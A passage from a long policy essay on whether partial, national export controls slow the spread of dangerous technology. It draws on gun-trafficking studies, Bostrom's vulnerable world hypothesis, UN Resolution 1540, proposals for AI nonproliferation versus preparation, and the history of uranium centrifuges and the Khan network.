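The 27% average also doesn't show who the missing holders are. It combines a 38% reduction among the seven importers with no reduction among the other three. The control has made nobody safer if those three are the dangerous ones, but 27% understates its effect if the danger comes from poorly equipped groups among the seven. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of AI systems that anyone can download, treats it as an open factual question whether current controls bind the actors of greatest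 concern. Its reasoning implies that two equally capable models may deserve different rules if would-be misusers can get a substitute for only one of them.

### Why one lax supplier can matter so much

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared several ways that people's separate efforts can combine to produce a public good, one that benefits everybody whether or not they contributed. Often the efforts add together. But on a low island where each owner builds the sea wall along their own land, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest-link" good. Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, applied the idea to the spread of weapons, among other problems, and showed that the way efforts combine can change which policy makes sense.

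Protection from single-holder harm, such as the release of a pandemic germ, depends mostly on the least strict supplier. A dangerous buyer needs only one willing seller, and once that seller exists, stricter controls elsewhere add little except delay. With cumulative harm, such as rifle violence, every supplier who refuses prevents some sales, even if others carry on. Much of the argument between critics and defenders of partial controls could therefore come from picturing different harms.

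Hirshleifer's analysis is more encouraging about cooperation. When protection depends on the weakest link, as with a flood wall built in sections by different owners, people are less tempted to leave the work to others because their neighbours cannot make up for a weak section. By this reasoning, a supplier government has a motive to match other suppliers' standards, since its own laxity could undo everybody's protection, including its own. But this assumes that every government wants the protection. A government that profits from the sale, or would be glad to see the buyer armed, has no such motive.

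The Office of Technology Assessment thought supplier groups could still help when some suppliers stayed out. Members share information about suspicious buyers, which keeps companies from contributing to a weapon by accident, and when most governments agree on a standard, they can press the few that reject it. In 1994 China was the main holdout from the nuclear, chemical and biological groups, and it joined the nuclear group in 2004.

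A group of attackers needs only one success. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analysed a contest in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. If all the attackers value the prize equally, only one of them makes an effort. If they value it differently, the one who acts may not be the one who wants it most, so a government that watches only its keenest enemy could miss the attack. But the model assumes that the attackers share the prize, which fits members of a violent movement with a common cause better than rival states that each want their own bomb.

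### Guns across state lines and into Mexico

The effect of partial controls is easier to test with guns than with nuclear weapons, whose history we can't rerun without export controls. Guns have many buyers, and gun laws differ from place to place and change on known dates.

*State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities* (Knight, 2013) used tracing data, which link a gun recovered from a crime in one state to the state it came from, to study how guns move between American states. There are no customs posts between states, so a strict state is much like a country whose neighbours will not cooperate. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between nearby states. According to Brown University's (2011) summary of the research, the largest flow was from Indiana to Illinois, where the authorities recovered more than 1,000 guns from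 Indiana in 2009. Florida, Georgia and Virginia were the largest sources for New York. Guns also tended to be involved in a larger share of crimes in states exposed to weak laws elsewhere.

The direction of this flow suggests that strict laws have some effect, though critics can also cite it as proof that guns still get into strict states. If criminals in New York could buy guns at home as easily as in Georgia, nobody would have a reason to bring them from Georgia. Dube and colleagues mention a report from a group of American mayors which found that guns bought in Georgia and Virginia sold illegally in New York at mark-ups of 300% to 600%. The influence of nearby states also suggests that strict laws matter, since distance would hardly make a difference if smuggling were free. The traces don't measure how many New Yorkers gave up on getting a gun, because they cover only guns that somebody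 obtained and the police later recovered.

Dube and colleagues used a change in federal law to estimate an effect on deaths. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many military-style semi-automatic weapons, often called assault weapons, for ten years. The law set the expiry date from the start, so the ban's end in September 2004 was not a response to violence in Mexico. California kept its own ban, in force since 1989, but Texas, Arizona and New Mexico had none. Assault weapons therefore became legal to sell in those three border states while remaining illegal to sell in California.

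The study covers killings from 2002 to 2006 in Mexican *municipios*, which are roughly equivalent to counties. Killings rose more near the crossings from the three states without a ban than near the crossings from California, and the rise began within three months of the ban's end. Homicides rose by 60% more at the non-California crossings than in places 100 miles away. The study's preferred estimate is 238 additional deaths a year within 100 miles of the border, about 21% of all homicides there. Nearly all of the additional deaths were shootings. Mexican soldiers also seized more rifles, the category that includes assault weapons, while handgun seizures showed no clear change.

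The result held after accounting for drug seizures, incomes, migration and other influences that could have made northern Mexico more violent in those years. The comparison with California rests on few places, though, because only three of the 38 *municipios* on the border lie opposite the state. A local event in those three, such as an understanding between gangs in Tijuana, could distort a direct comparison. The main estimate reduces this problem by using distance to the crossings across 106 *municipios*, although few of them are near California.

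Killings did not detectably fall when the ban was introduced in 1994. Dube and colleagues explain this by Mexican politics. In the early 1990s one party still dominated, and drug gangs had settled arrangements with its officials, which kept violence down. By 2004 competitive elections had disrupted many of these arrangements, and killings rose most where local elections had become most competitive. A simpler reason may be that the 1994 law also let people keep and resell weapons they already owned, so supply would have tightened only slowly. Either way, the rise in killings after a control ends is a poor guide to how many lives a new control would save in its first years.

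Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that controls only affect law-abiding people. Mexican drug gangs were determined, rich and violent, already ran smuggling routes, and could also buy arms through Central America. Yet a change in what Texas shops could sell appears to have changed the number of deaths across the border, and California's ban seems to have kept protecting its Mexican neighbours even though guns could be driven in from Arizona. The harm in this case was cumulative, however, so the study doesn't show that controls would work against a weapon that needs to get through only once.

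### Costs to lawful users, and time that nobody uses

A sceptic can accept all of this and still oppose a particular control because it mostly burdens people who meant no harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, calls this problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff": a restriction on what AI systems can do may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. The paper still supports restrictions when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can target the dangerous ability, conditions that would rule out many broad controls.

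In the early 1990s, American exporters applied for licences for goods worth $23.9 billion, and the government refused about $0.8 billion of that. In 1992 it refused $7.4 million of exports controlled for their possible use in chemical or biological weapons and approved up to $319.5 million, or up to 43 times as much. Defenders can cite these figures as evidence that the controls interfered with very little trade, though the refusals omit customers whom companies never approached and those who got tired of waiting and bought elsewhere.

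In a manufacturers' survey of 42 large exporters from the same year, the average firm had 24 employees working on licences and spent $1.3 million a year on compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that these firms were not typical, and that nobody could tell how much of the expense came from rules against weapons of mass destruction rather than from other export rules. It also said that controls are politically difficult because their benefits are long-term, hard to see and shared by the whole nation, while a few firms bear the costs immediately.

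When harm is cumulative, the control's benefit can be measured in "holder-years", the number of holders in each year added up over the decade. In the invented example with a 10% yearly chance, the total is 41 holder-years without the control and 29 with it, if the year in which an actor succeeds counts as a full one. The control is therefore worth its cost if the harm that one holder does in a year is more than about a twelfth of what the control costs over the decade. That might be a low bar for a nerve agent and a high one for a fast computer chip that most buyers would use for weather forecasts.

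The benefit of delay can't be calculated this way for single-holder harm, because it depends on whether people use the time to build defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". If each extra year of preparation reduced the eventual damage by a tenth, the half-year gained in the 10% case would save around 5% of the damage. If nobody prepared, it would only postpone the damage. Governments may also not know how much time they have left. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that measures to keep AI know-how and data from spreading would delay forbidden research at first, but would give no continuing assurance that it had not advanced.

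## Two responses to the gap: wider enforcement, or preparation for spread

Critics and defenders of national controls agree that some technology gets past these controls, but disagree about what a government should do next. It can try to extend enforcement to places its own law does not reach, by persuading or compelling other states to adopt the same rules. Or it can assume the technology will spread anyway, and use the time before it does to limit the damage.

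### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most far-reaching argument for wider enforcement. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

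The paper illustrates a black ball with an alternate history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But suppose Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough. The US government could close every physics department, but some of the dismissed physicists would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. An American ban would fail because anyone could make the weapon from materials found in every country.

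The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

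- States have limited powers of preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is weak. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

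Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world, and they call for different remedies:

| What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing in every state, and global governance to deal with states that refuse |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive weapon | A nuclear arms race in which whoever strikes first survives | Global governance |
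| Many people each profit from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, usually without closer surveillance |
| An experiment has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first, if others do not then rush in |

The first row matters most for national controls. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device with a year's work. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a germ that kills billions after one release, a clear case of single-holder harm, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

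Ordinary remedies work poorly against the germ. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Reducing the number of such people also helps little, because nobody knows whether it would take one of them or thousands to devastate civilisation with a given technology. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people reduces that number by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the number needed could lie anywhere across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving would change the outcome in 5% to 10% of cases, which matches the rough estimate in Bostrom's paper.

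The remaining option is to monitor everyone. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", each person would wear a device round the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrive, and officers could send the police to anyone who seems to be preparing an attack. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. A single country that stayed out could undo the protection, even if it did so because its constitution guarantees privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

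Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way.

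States could avoid some of these dangers by waiting to build a surveillance system until a black ball appeared, but building one takes years and they might have only days of warning. They could instead build the system early and leave it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests a design that works only when several independent parties agree. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve that in practice.

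He advises starting with partial measures, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories. He would also discourage research into laser enrichment, which American regulators licensed in 2012.

The argument for surveillance depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and Bostrom gives no probability. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. Experiments probably can't settle the matter, so a government would have to accept the certain drawbacks of total surveillance to avert a danger of unknown size.

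### Obliging every state to legislate

A much milder kind of wider enforcement already exists for weapons of mass destruction. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council to call on all UN members to criminalise the spread of these weapons and adopt strict export controls, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* in April 2004.

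Under the resolution, every state must pass and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also cover accomplices and funders. States must account for and guard related materials, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, re-exports and goods in transit. Unlike a treaty, which binds only the states that join it, the resolution binds every state. A legal briefing from Chatham House, a British research institute, explains that the Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it had declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace.

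The resolution fits the *Lotus* rule because each state enforces its own law only at home. If all of them do so, a smuggler has no lawless country to work from. But the required ban covers only non-state actors, which the resolution defines as people or bodies not acting under a state's lawful authority. A government's own weapons programme therefore falls outside the ban, though other states must still control exports that might supply it.

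According to the United Nations, 185 states had submitted a first report on what they had done by August 2025, and eight had not. A report does not prove that a state enforces its laws. The United Nations also recorded that, at a Security Council meeting in 2025, delegates said some states struggle to obtain the necessary expertise, and several, including those from Sierra Leone and South Korea, stressed the need for technical help. Such gaps are a serious weakness if a buyer needs only one careless supplier.

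The committee that oversees the resolution has also worked slowly. The committee's first voluntary guide to national export controls came more than 20 years after the resolution, and UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, calls it a milestone. The committee's annual briefing to the Council was due in March 2026, but the Council had not yet appointed that year's chairs, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president. In the UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all States to fully implement*, Britain offers other states legal and regulatory expertise and says that the committee and its experts need to be able to function properly.

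Resolution 1540 is also open to an objection of principle, because it required most of the world's legislatures to pass criminal laws under terms they had little part in writing. Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts that the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the ten elected members or the public. Those five are also the nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. Criddle's complaint about foreign statutes applies here, though less strongly, because UN members have accepted the Charter and each parliament still writes its own law.

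### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the same model to AI. They want to keep the most dangerous systems from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their nonproliferation plan has three parts:

- "Compute security" means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any intended transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, from the time signals take to reach it, and shut down if it were in the wrong country.
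- "Information security" means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft or leaks. Companies would restrict access to weights, and governments would help them to vet staff. Governments would also agree on a ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- "AI security" means stopping customers from misusing a model that its developer keeps under control. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of researchers who need sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards.

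The plan relies on countries' shared interests to work across national borders. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials, because terrorists with stolen uranium would have threatened both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree to guard its AI chips for the same reason.

The plan does not include protecting American models from Chinese spies. That protection could take years of extreme effort, and it would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Omitting it also makes the plan easier for Beijing to accept than one meant to preserve an American lead.

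Rivalry between great powers could still defeat chip tracking. The United States also restricts chip sales to hold back China's AI industry, so Chinese officials may doubt that a tracking device in an American chip is there only to catch terrorists. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also expect great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. A government that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its chips. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in effect that hiding would not work, since satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, and that openness would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

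### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal for wider enforcement is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four "guardrails":

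- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are aims, and the statement does not say how governments would enforce them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed standards. The first guardrail will be hard to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

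Britain intends to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). It also sought a treaty on cluster munitions before passing its own law, and that treaty took effect without the United States or China. An AI agreement without them would leave out the countries with the leading developers, and Krasodomski says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs both to join.

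Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that even a crisis would be enough, which is that the United States and the Soviet Union knew for decades that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet achieved only limited disarmament.

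### Toner's argument for preparation

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people would try, that society is not ready, and that one attack could be catastrophic. She disagrees that strict nonproliferation is the only way to manage the risk.

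Her argument begins with the fact that training the best model in the world gets more expensive each year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

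If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a capability that cost $1 billion at first would cost $1 million after six years. Costs would fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year, so a control that smugglers could get around, but only at triple the training cost, would delay a group with a fixed budget by about a year. A tenfold increase would delay it by two. One example is weak evidence for a steady rate, and the delay disappears if somebody publishes a suitable model for anyone to download. But if costs do keep falling, a price barrier that might permanently stop a group from acquiring a uranium plant would only postpone its access to AI.

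Falling costs mean that a control on a fixed capability has to cover more people every year. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by monitoring a few large enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI resembles this world because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

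A policy has a "frontier target" if it concerns whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and a "fixed-capability target" if it concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the US power grid. Regulators can keep up with the frontier because few organisations can afford to build the most advanced systems, but they cannot keep a fixed capability scarce for long.

Toner calls export controls on chips useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

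During what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, people therefore already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could use it to train the companies that run power and water systems, to build the latest AI hacking skills into defensive software before attackers get them, or to stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these ideas as a sketch and says she is no expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

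Limited controls can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports keeping the newest models private for a time. Better forecasting can also lengthen it by helping people see the danger sooner. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI has said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help with this.

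Toner admits that preparation may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave too little time to prepare, for instance if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument also leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI itself, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans. Most of the Manchester Compact addresses that risk, so her objections to nonproliferation don't count against the Compact.

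### What preparation involves, and why governments neglect it

In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues set out a framework for preparing for spread. They separate "capability-modifying" measures, which affect which AI systems exist and who gets them, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. They compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences. They also note that even if some countries require safeguards, more permissive ones will probably remain.

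In Bernardi and colleagues' framework, adaptation can work at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff names and contact details private (avoidance). It can train its staff to recognise such emails (defence). It can also put false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief learns less (remedy). Society has to keep assessing new risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience", and they recommend that AI companies release models in stages to allow time for it.

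Preparation appeals to national governments largely because they can do much of it within their own jurisdiction. Britain, for example, can make its hospitals fix their software without China's agreement. But a country that prepares well is still exposed to an epidemic that starts in a country that did not.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the argument further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They are wary of "extraordinary" government intervention, which they identify by three features: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By this test, the order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models in June 2026 was fairly extraordinary, because the executive issued it alone, over a possible misuse,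 and harmless users lost access.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect such interventions to escalate. Chip controls alone will not keep a dangerous capability scarce, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models next, then paid access to private ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. One technical advance that made training much cheaper could still defeat all of these restrictions. They prefer many separate defences, so that no single failure is decisive.

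Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. Software tools that anyone can download have for years found programming flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that, for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The precedent is weaker for biology, because a software company can send out a repair in hours, while a vaccine takes far longer. For biology, they propose making the later steps of an attack harder, such as obtaining materials and equipment.

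The biggest difficulty with preparation may be that governments do not do it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive can restrict a few AI companies with a single decision. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why extraordinary measures are tempting, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. This is a problem for their own position, because if the government is as bad at ordinary policymaking as they say, it may waste the time it has to prepare.

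Britain is trying both responses. Burnham announced the Compact days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had enabled. In the same statement, the Prime Minister's Office promised a law requiring providers of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and £500 million for testing advanced AI and strengthening defences.

### Agreement on a short delay

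In practice, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. When Toner questions people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want new capabilities kept from open release for a year or two, American models protected from Chinese theft, and time for defenders to adapt. She accepts most of that. Many of them also worry about AI takeover at least as much as misuse, and expect progress to be so fast that controls would matter only briefly. She thinks they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, which makes them appear to be asking for permanent and highly invasive controls.

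Toner makes an exception for Hendrycks and colleagues, whom she reads as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. But in the 14 April 2025 version of their paper, they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives policymakers time to increase resilience. Like Toner, they mention stockpiling protective equipment. Bostrom also allows that a black ball might be hard to use for its first few years, and that screening laboratory staff in that period could give states time to find a more lasting solution.

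They still disagree about how much time there is. Toner writes of a couple of years, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Part of the difference comes from what they measure. Toner's couple of years is the time until a capability runs on a gaming chip, and a downloadable model may need much more expensive hardware. But a well-funded group could rent that hardware, so the shorter figure is safer for planning against one.

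They also differ over what to do if no defence exists. Bostrom points out that some destructive technologies may keep their advantage however long defenders work. In that case, extra time would not help, and preparation could do little except make the attack harder to carry out. The proposals for biology converge on that aim. Bostrom wants a small number of closely monitored companies to make all synthetic DNA, while Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, wants better screening of orders. But a customer turned away by a British company can try a supplier in a country that doesn't require screening, so this form of preparation also depends on other countries' rules.

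## Can a determined state build the technology without imports? Evidence from uranium centrifuges

A foreign supplier's lax rules matter much less to a government that can make the technology itself. If most governments could do that, export controls would do little more than inconvenience them, however many suppliers took part. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, because about 20 countries have acquired centrifuges since the 1950s, some with foreign help and some without. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, compared their histories. Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) concludes that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help.

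### Why the centrifuge became the test case

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form, which slightly separates the isotopes, and a plant repeats this in many machines until the share of uranium-235 is high enough. Since the same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, a government can build a plant openly for fuel and decide later whether to make a bomb.

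Enrichment once took an enormous plant. The wartime American plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage from Kemp's article quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year would have fitted into a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

John McCone, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned in 1960 that a centrifuge plant could be "simply housed" and would be hard to detect in operation. The United States asked every centrifuge research programme in the West to keep its designs secret, and all complied. But the commission had already published the basics, as Kemp recounts in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The Soviet Union had perfected a simple centrifuge in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian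 scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later reproduced the machine in the United States under contract. The commission released Zippe's reports between 1958 and 1960, partly because it doubted the design's potential and partly because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient. Within a decade, nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

American policy on nuclear fuel also gave other governments a reason to want centrifuges. To keep plutonium scarce, Washington promoted reactors that were bad at producing it. These reactors ran on enriched uranium, which customers in the 1950s and 1960s could in practice buy only from major nuclear powers. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared demand would exceed its capacity, and its customers saw how dependent they were. This is an early case of a supply-side control encouraging domestic production.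 But Kemp thinks many of the programmes, perhaps most, also appealed to governments because they would bring a bomb within reach.

### Fourteen countries out of twenty

According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies. Published summaries of his result differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal resources. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins says that 13 of 20 states needed no outside help. Kemp writes in his chapter that of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 14 developed them, without foreign assistance, to a level suitable for making weapons.

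The programmes were also quick, taking 25 months on average, give or take 11, to get a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British teams that started in 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff, and each took about 15 months. Australia's was the slowest of the independent programmes, at almost six years, but it never employed more than six people.

Kemp accepts that technology was a real barrier in the 1950s, but it faded during the 1970s and 1980s because the centrifuge needed for a bomb stayed the same while ordinary industry kept improving. Export controls could do little about this, since they cover specialised goods and a basic centrifuge needs few of them. Broader "catch-all" controls let a government stop the sale of any item it suspects is for a weapons programme, but only if it already knows about the programme.

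All 20 countries acquired centrifuges, so 14 out of 20 is not a success rate, because a government that tried and gave up early would not be counted. The history also includes rich industrial countries such as France, Japan, Sweden and Italy. Kemp infers from the small teams and modest equipment that many or most developing countries could do the same. That is reasonable, but a team of 15 in Britain could draw on suppliers and technical advice that a similar team in a poorer country might not have.

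The phrase "without foreign assistance" also needs qualifying, because almost all the programmes that began after 1960 started from reports that the US government had published. These programmes show what a country can do alone once the basic knowledge is public, but they are weaker evidence about a technology whose inventors have kept it secret.

The cost is also disputed. In the article, Kemp writes that a small centrifuge plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, while Acton's minimum was a few hundred million. They may differ partly because they have different standards for a useful plant. In the chapter, Kemp also estimates the price of the machines from what a German firm asked for a small batch in 1959, adjusted for inflation. A secret programme would probably waste a lot of money on mistakes. But most governments that want a bomb badly enough could afford even Acton's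 figure.

Nuclear weapons programmes became slower as the technology got easier, which suggests that technology was not the main obstacle. The political scientist Jacques Hymans reports in *The threat of nuclear proliferation* that every dedicated weapons project launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten launched since then have.

Kemp argues that a government still has to know how to run a research programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this because of their own politics and bureaucracy. He concedes that export controls make such problems worse, and expects this to remain an important barrier for a small subset of the states that seek centrifuges in future. That concession may be significant, because the subset has included Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Controls that mainly hinder badly run dictatorships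 could be worth having even if they would never have stopped a better-run state such as Sweden.

Kemp would keep some controls because they hold back more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. As Jenkins reads him, they also make a government spend time on problems that a supplier would have solved. But Kemp wants policy to focus on reducing governments' desire for the bomb, by reducing the threats they face and making its pursuit shameful. He writes that "half-century-old technology controls cannot possibly hold up forever". Many of the countries in his study gained the ability to build a weapon but did not build one, for reasons that have more to do with alliances and treaties than with centrifuges.

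### The Khan network

Pakistan started to build a simple centrifuge from public sources, but chose to buy and steal the technology instead. Its reasons go back to January 1972, a month after it lost a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's nuclear scientists and asked for a bomb within three years. *Could Anything Be Done To Stop Them* (Perkovich, 2006) describes a country that was short of trained engineers and whose leaders were unwilling to wait.

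Pakistan first planned to use plutonium, which it would extract from used reactor fuel in a plant bought from France. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries began to tighten their rules. France insisted on international inspections at the plant. The US Defense Department agreed to sell Pakistan 110 attack aircraft on condition that Pakistan gave up the plant. France cancelled the contract in 1978. This pressure had made the plutonium route much slower, and Pakistan's first bomb used uranium.

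By then Pakistan had Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the enrichment consortium. After the Indian test he wrote to Bhutto offering his help. He took centrifuge plans and the names of suppliers, and in January 1976 he went home to lead the uranium programme. British, Canadian, Dutch, Swiss and especially German engineers later assisted Pakistan or its customers, so no single government had jurisdiction over the whole network.

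The rules that might have stopped Khan arrived late. In 1978 the United States began requiring countries that bought its nuclear technology to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same rule until 1992. Pakistan had a rudimentary nuclear weapon by 1987. The United States also chose to overlook Pakistan's program. It needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and every year from 1986 to 1989 the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive. Some American officials thought these certifications stretched the truth. The United States imposed major sanctions in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan is therefore a poor test of what strict controls could have achieved, but it may be a fair example of how governments apply them.

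Khan went on to sell what he had stolen. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, he first transferred incomplete designs and some components to Iran in the late 1980s, then fuller designs in the mid-1990s. Libya and North Korea were also customers. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and they eventually penetrated the network deeply enough to follow a shipment of parts from the factory. In 2003 the authorities intercepted the parts aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. Libya gave up its programme, and a photograph in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* shows President George W. Bush inspecting Libyan equipment at a laboratory in Tennessee.

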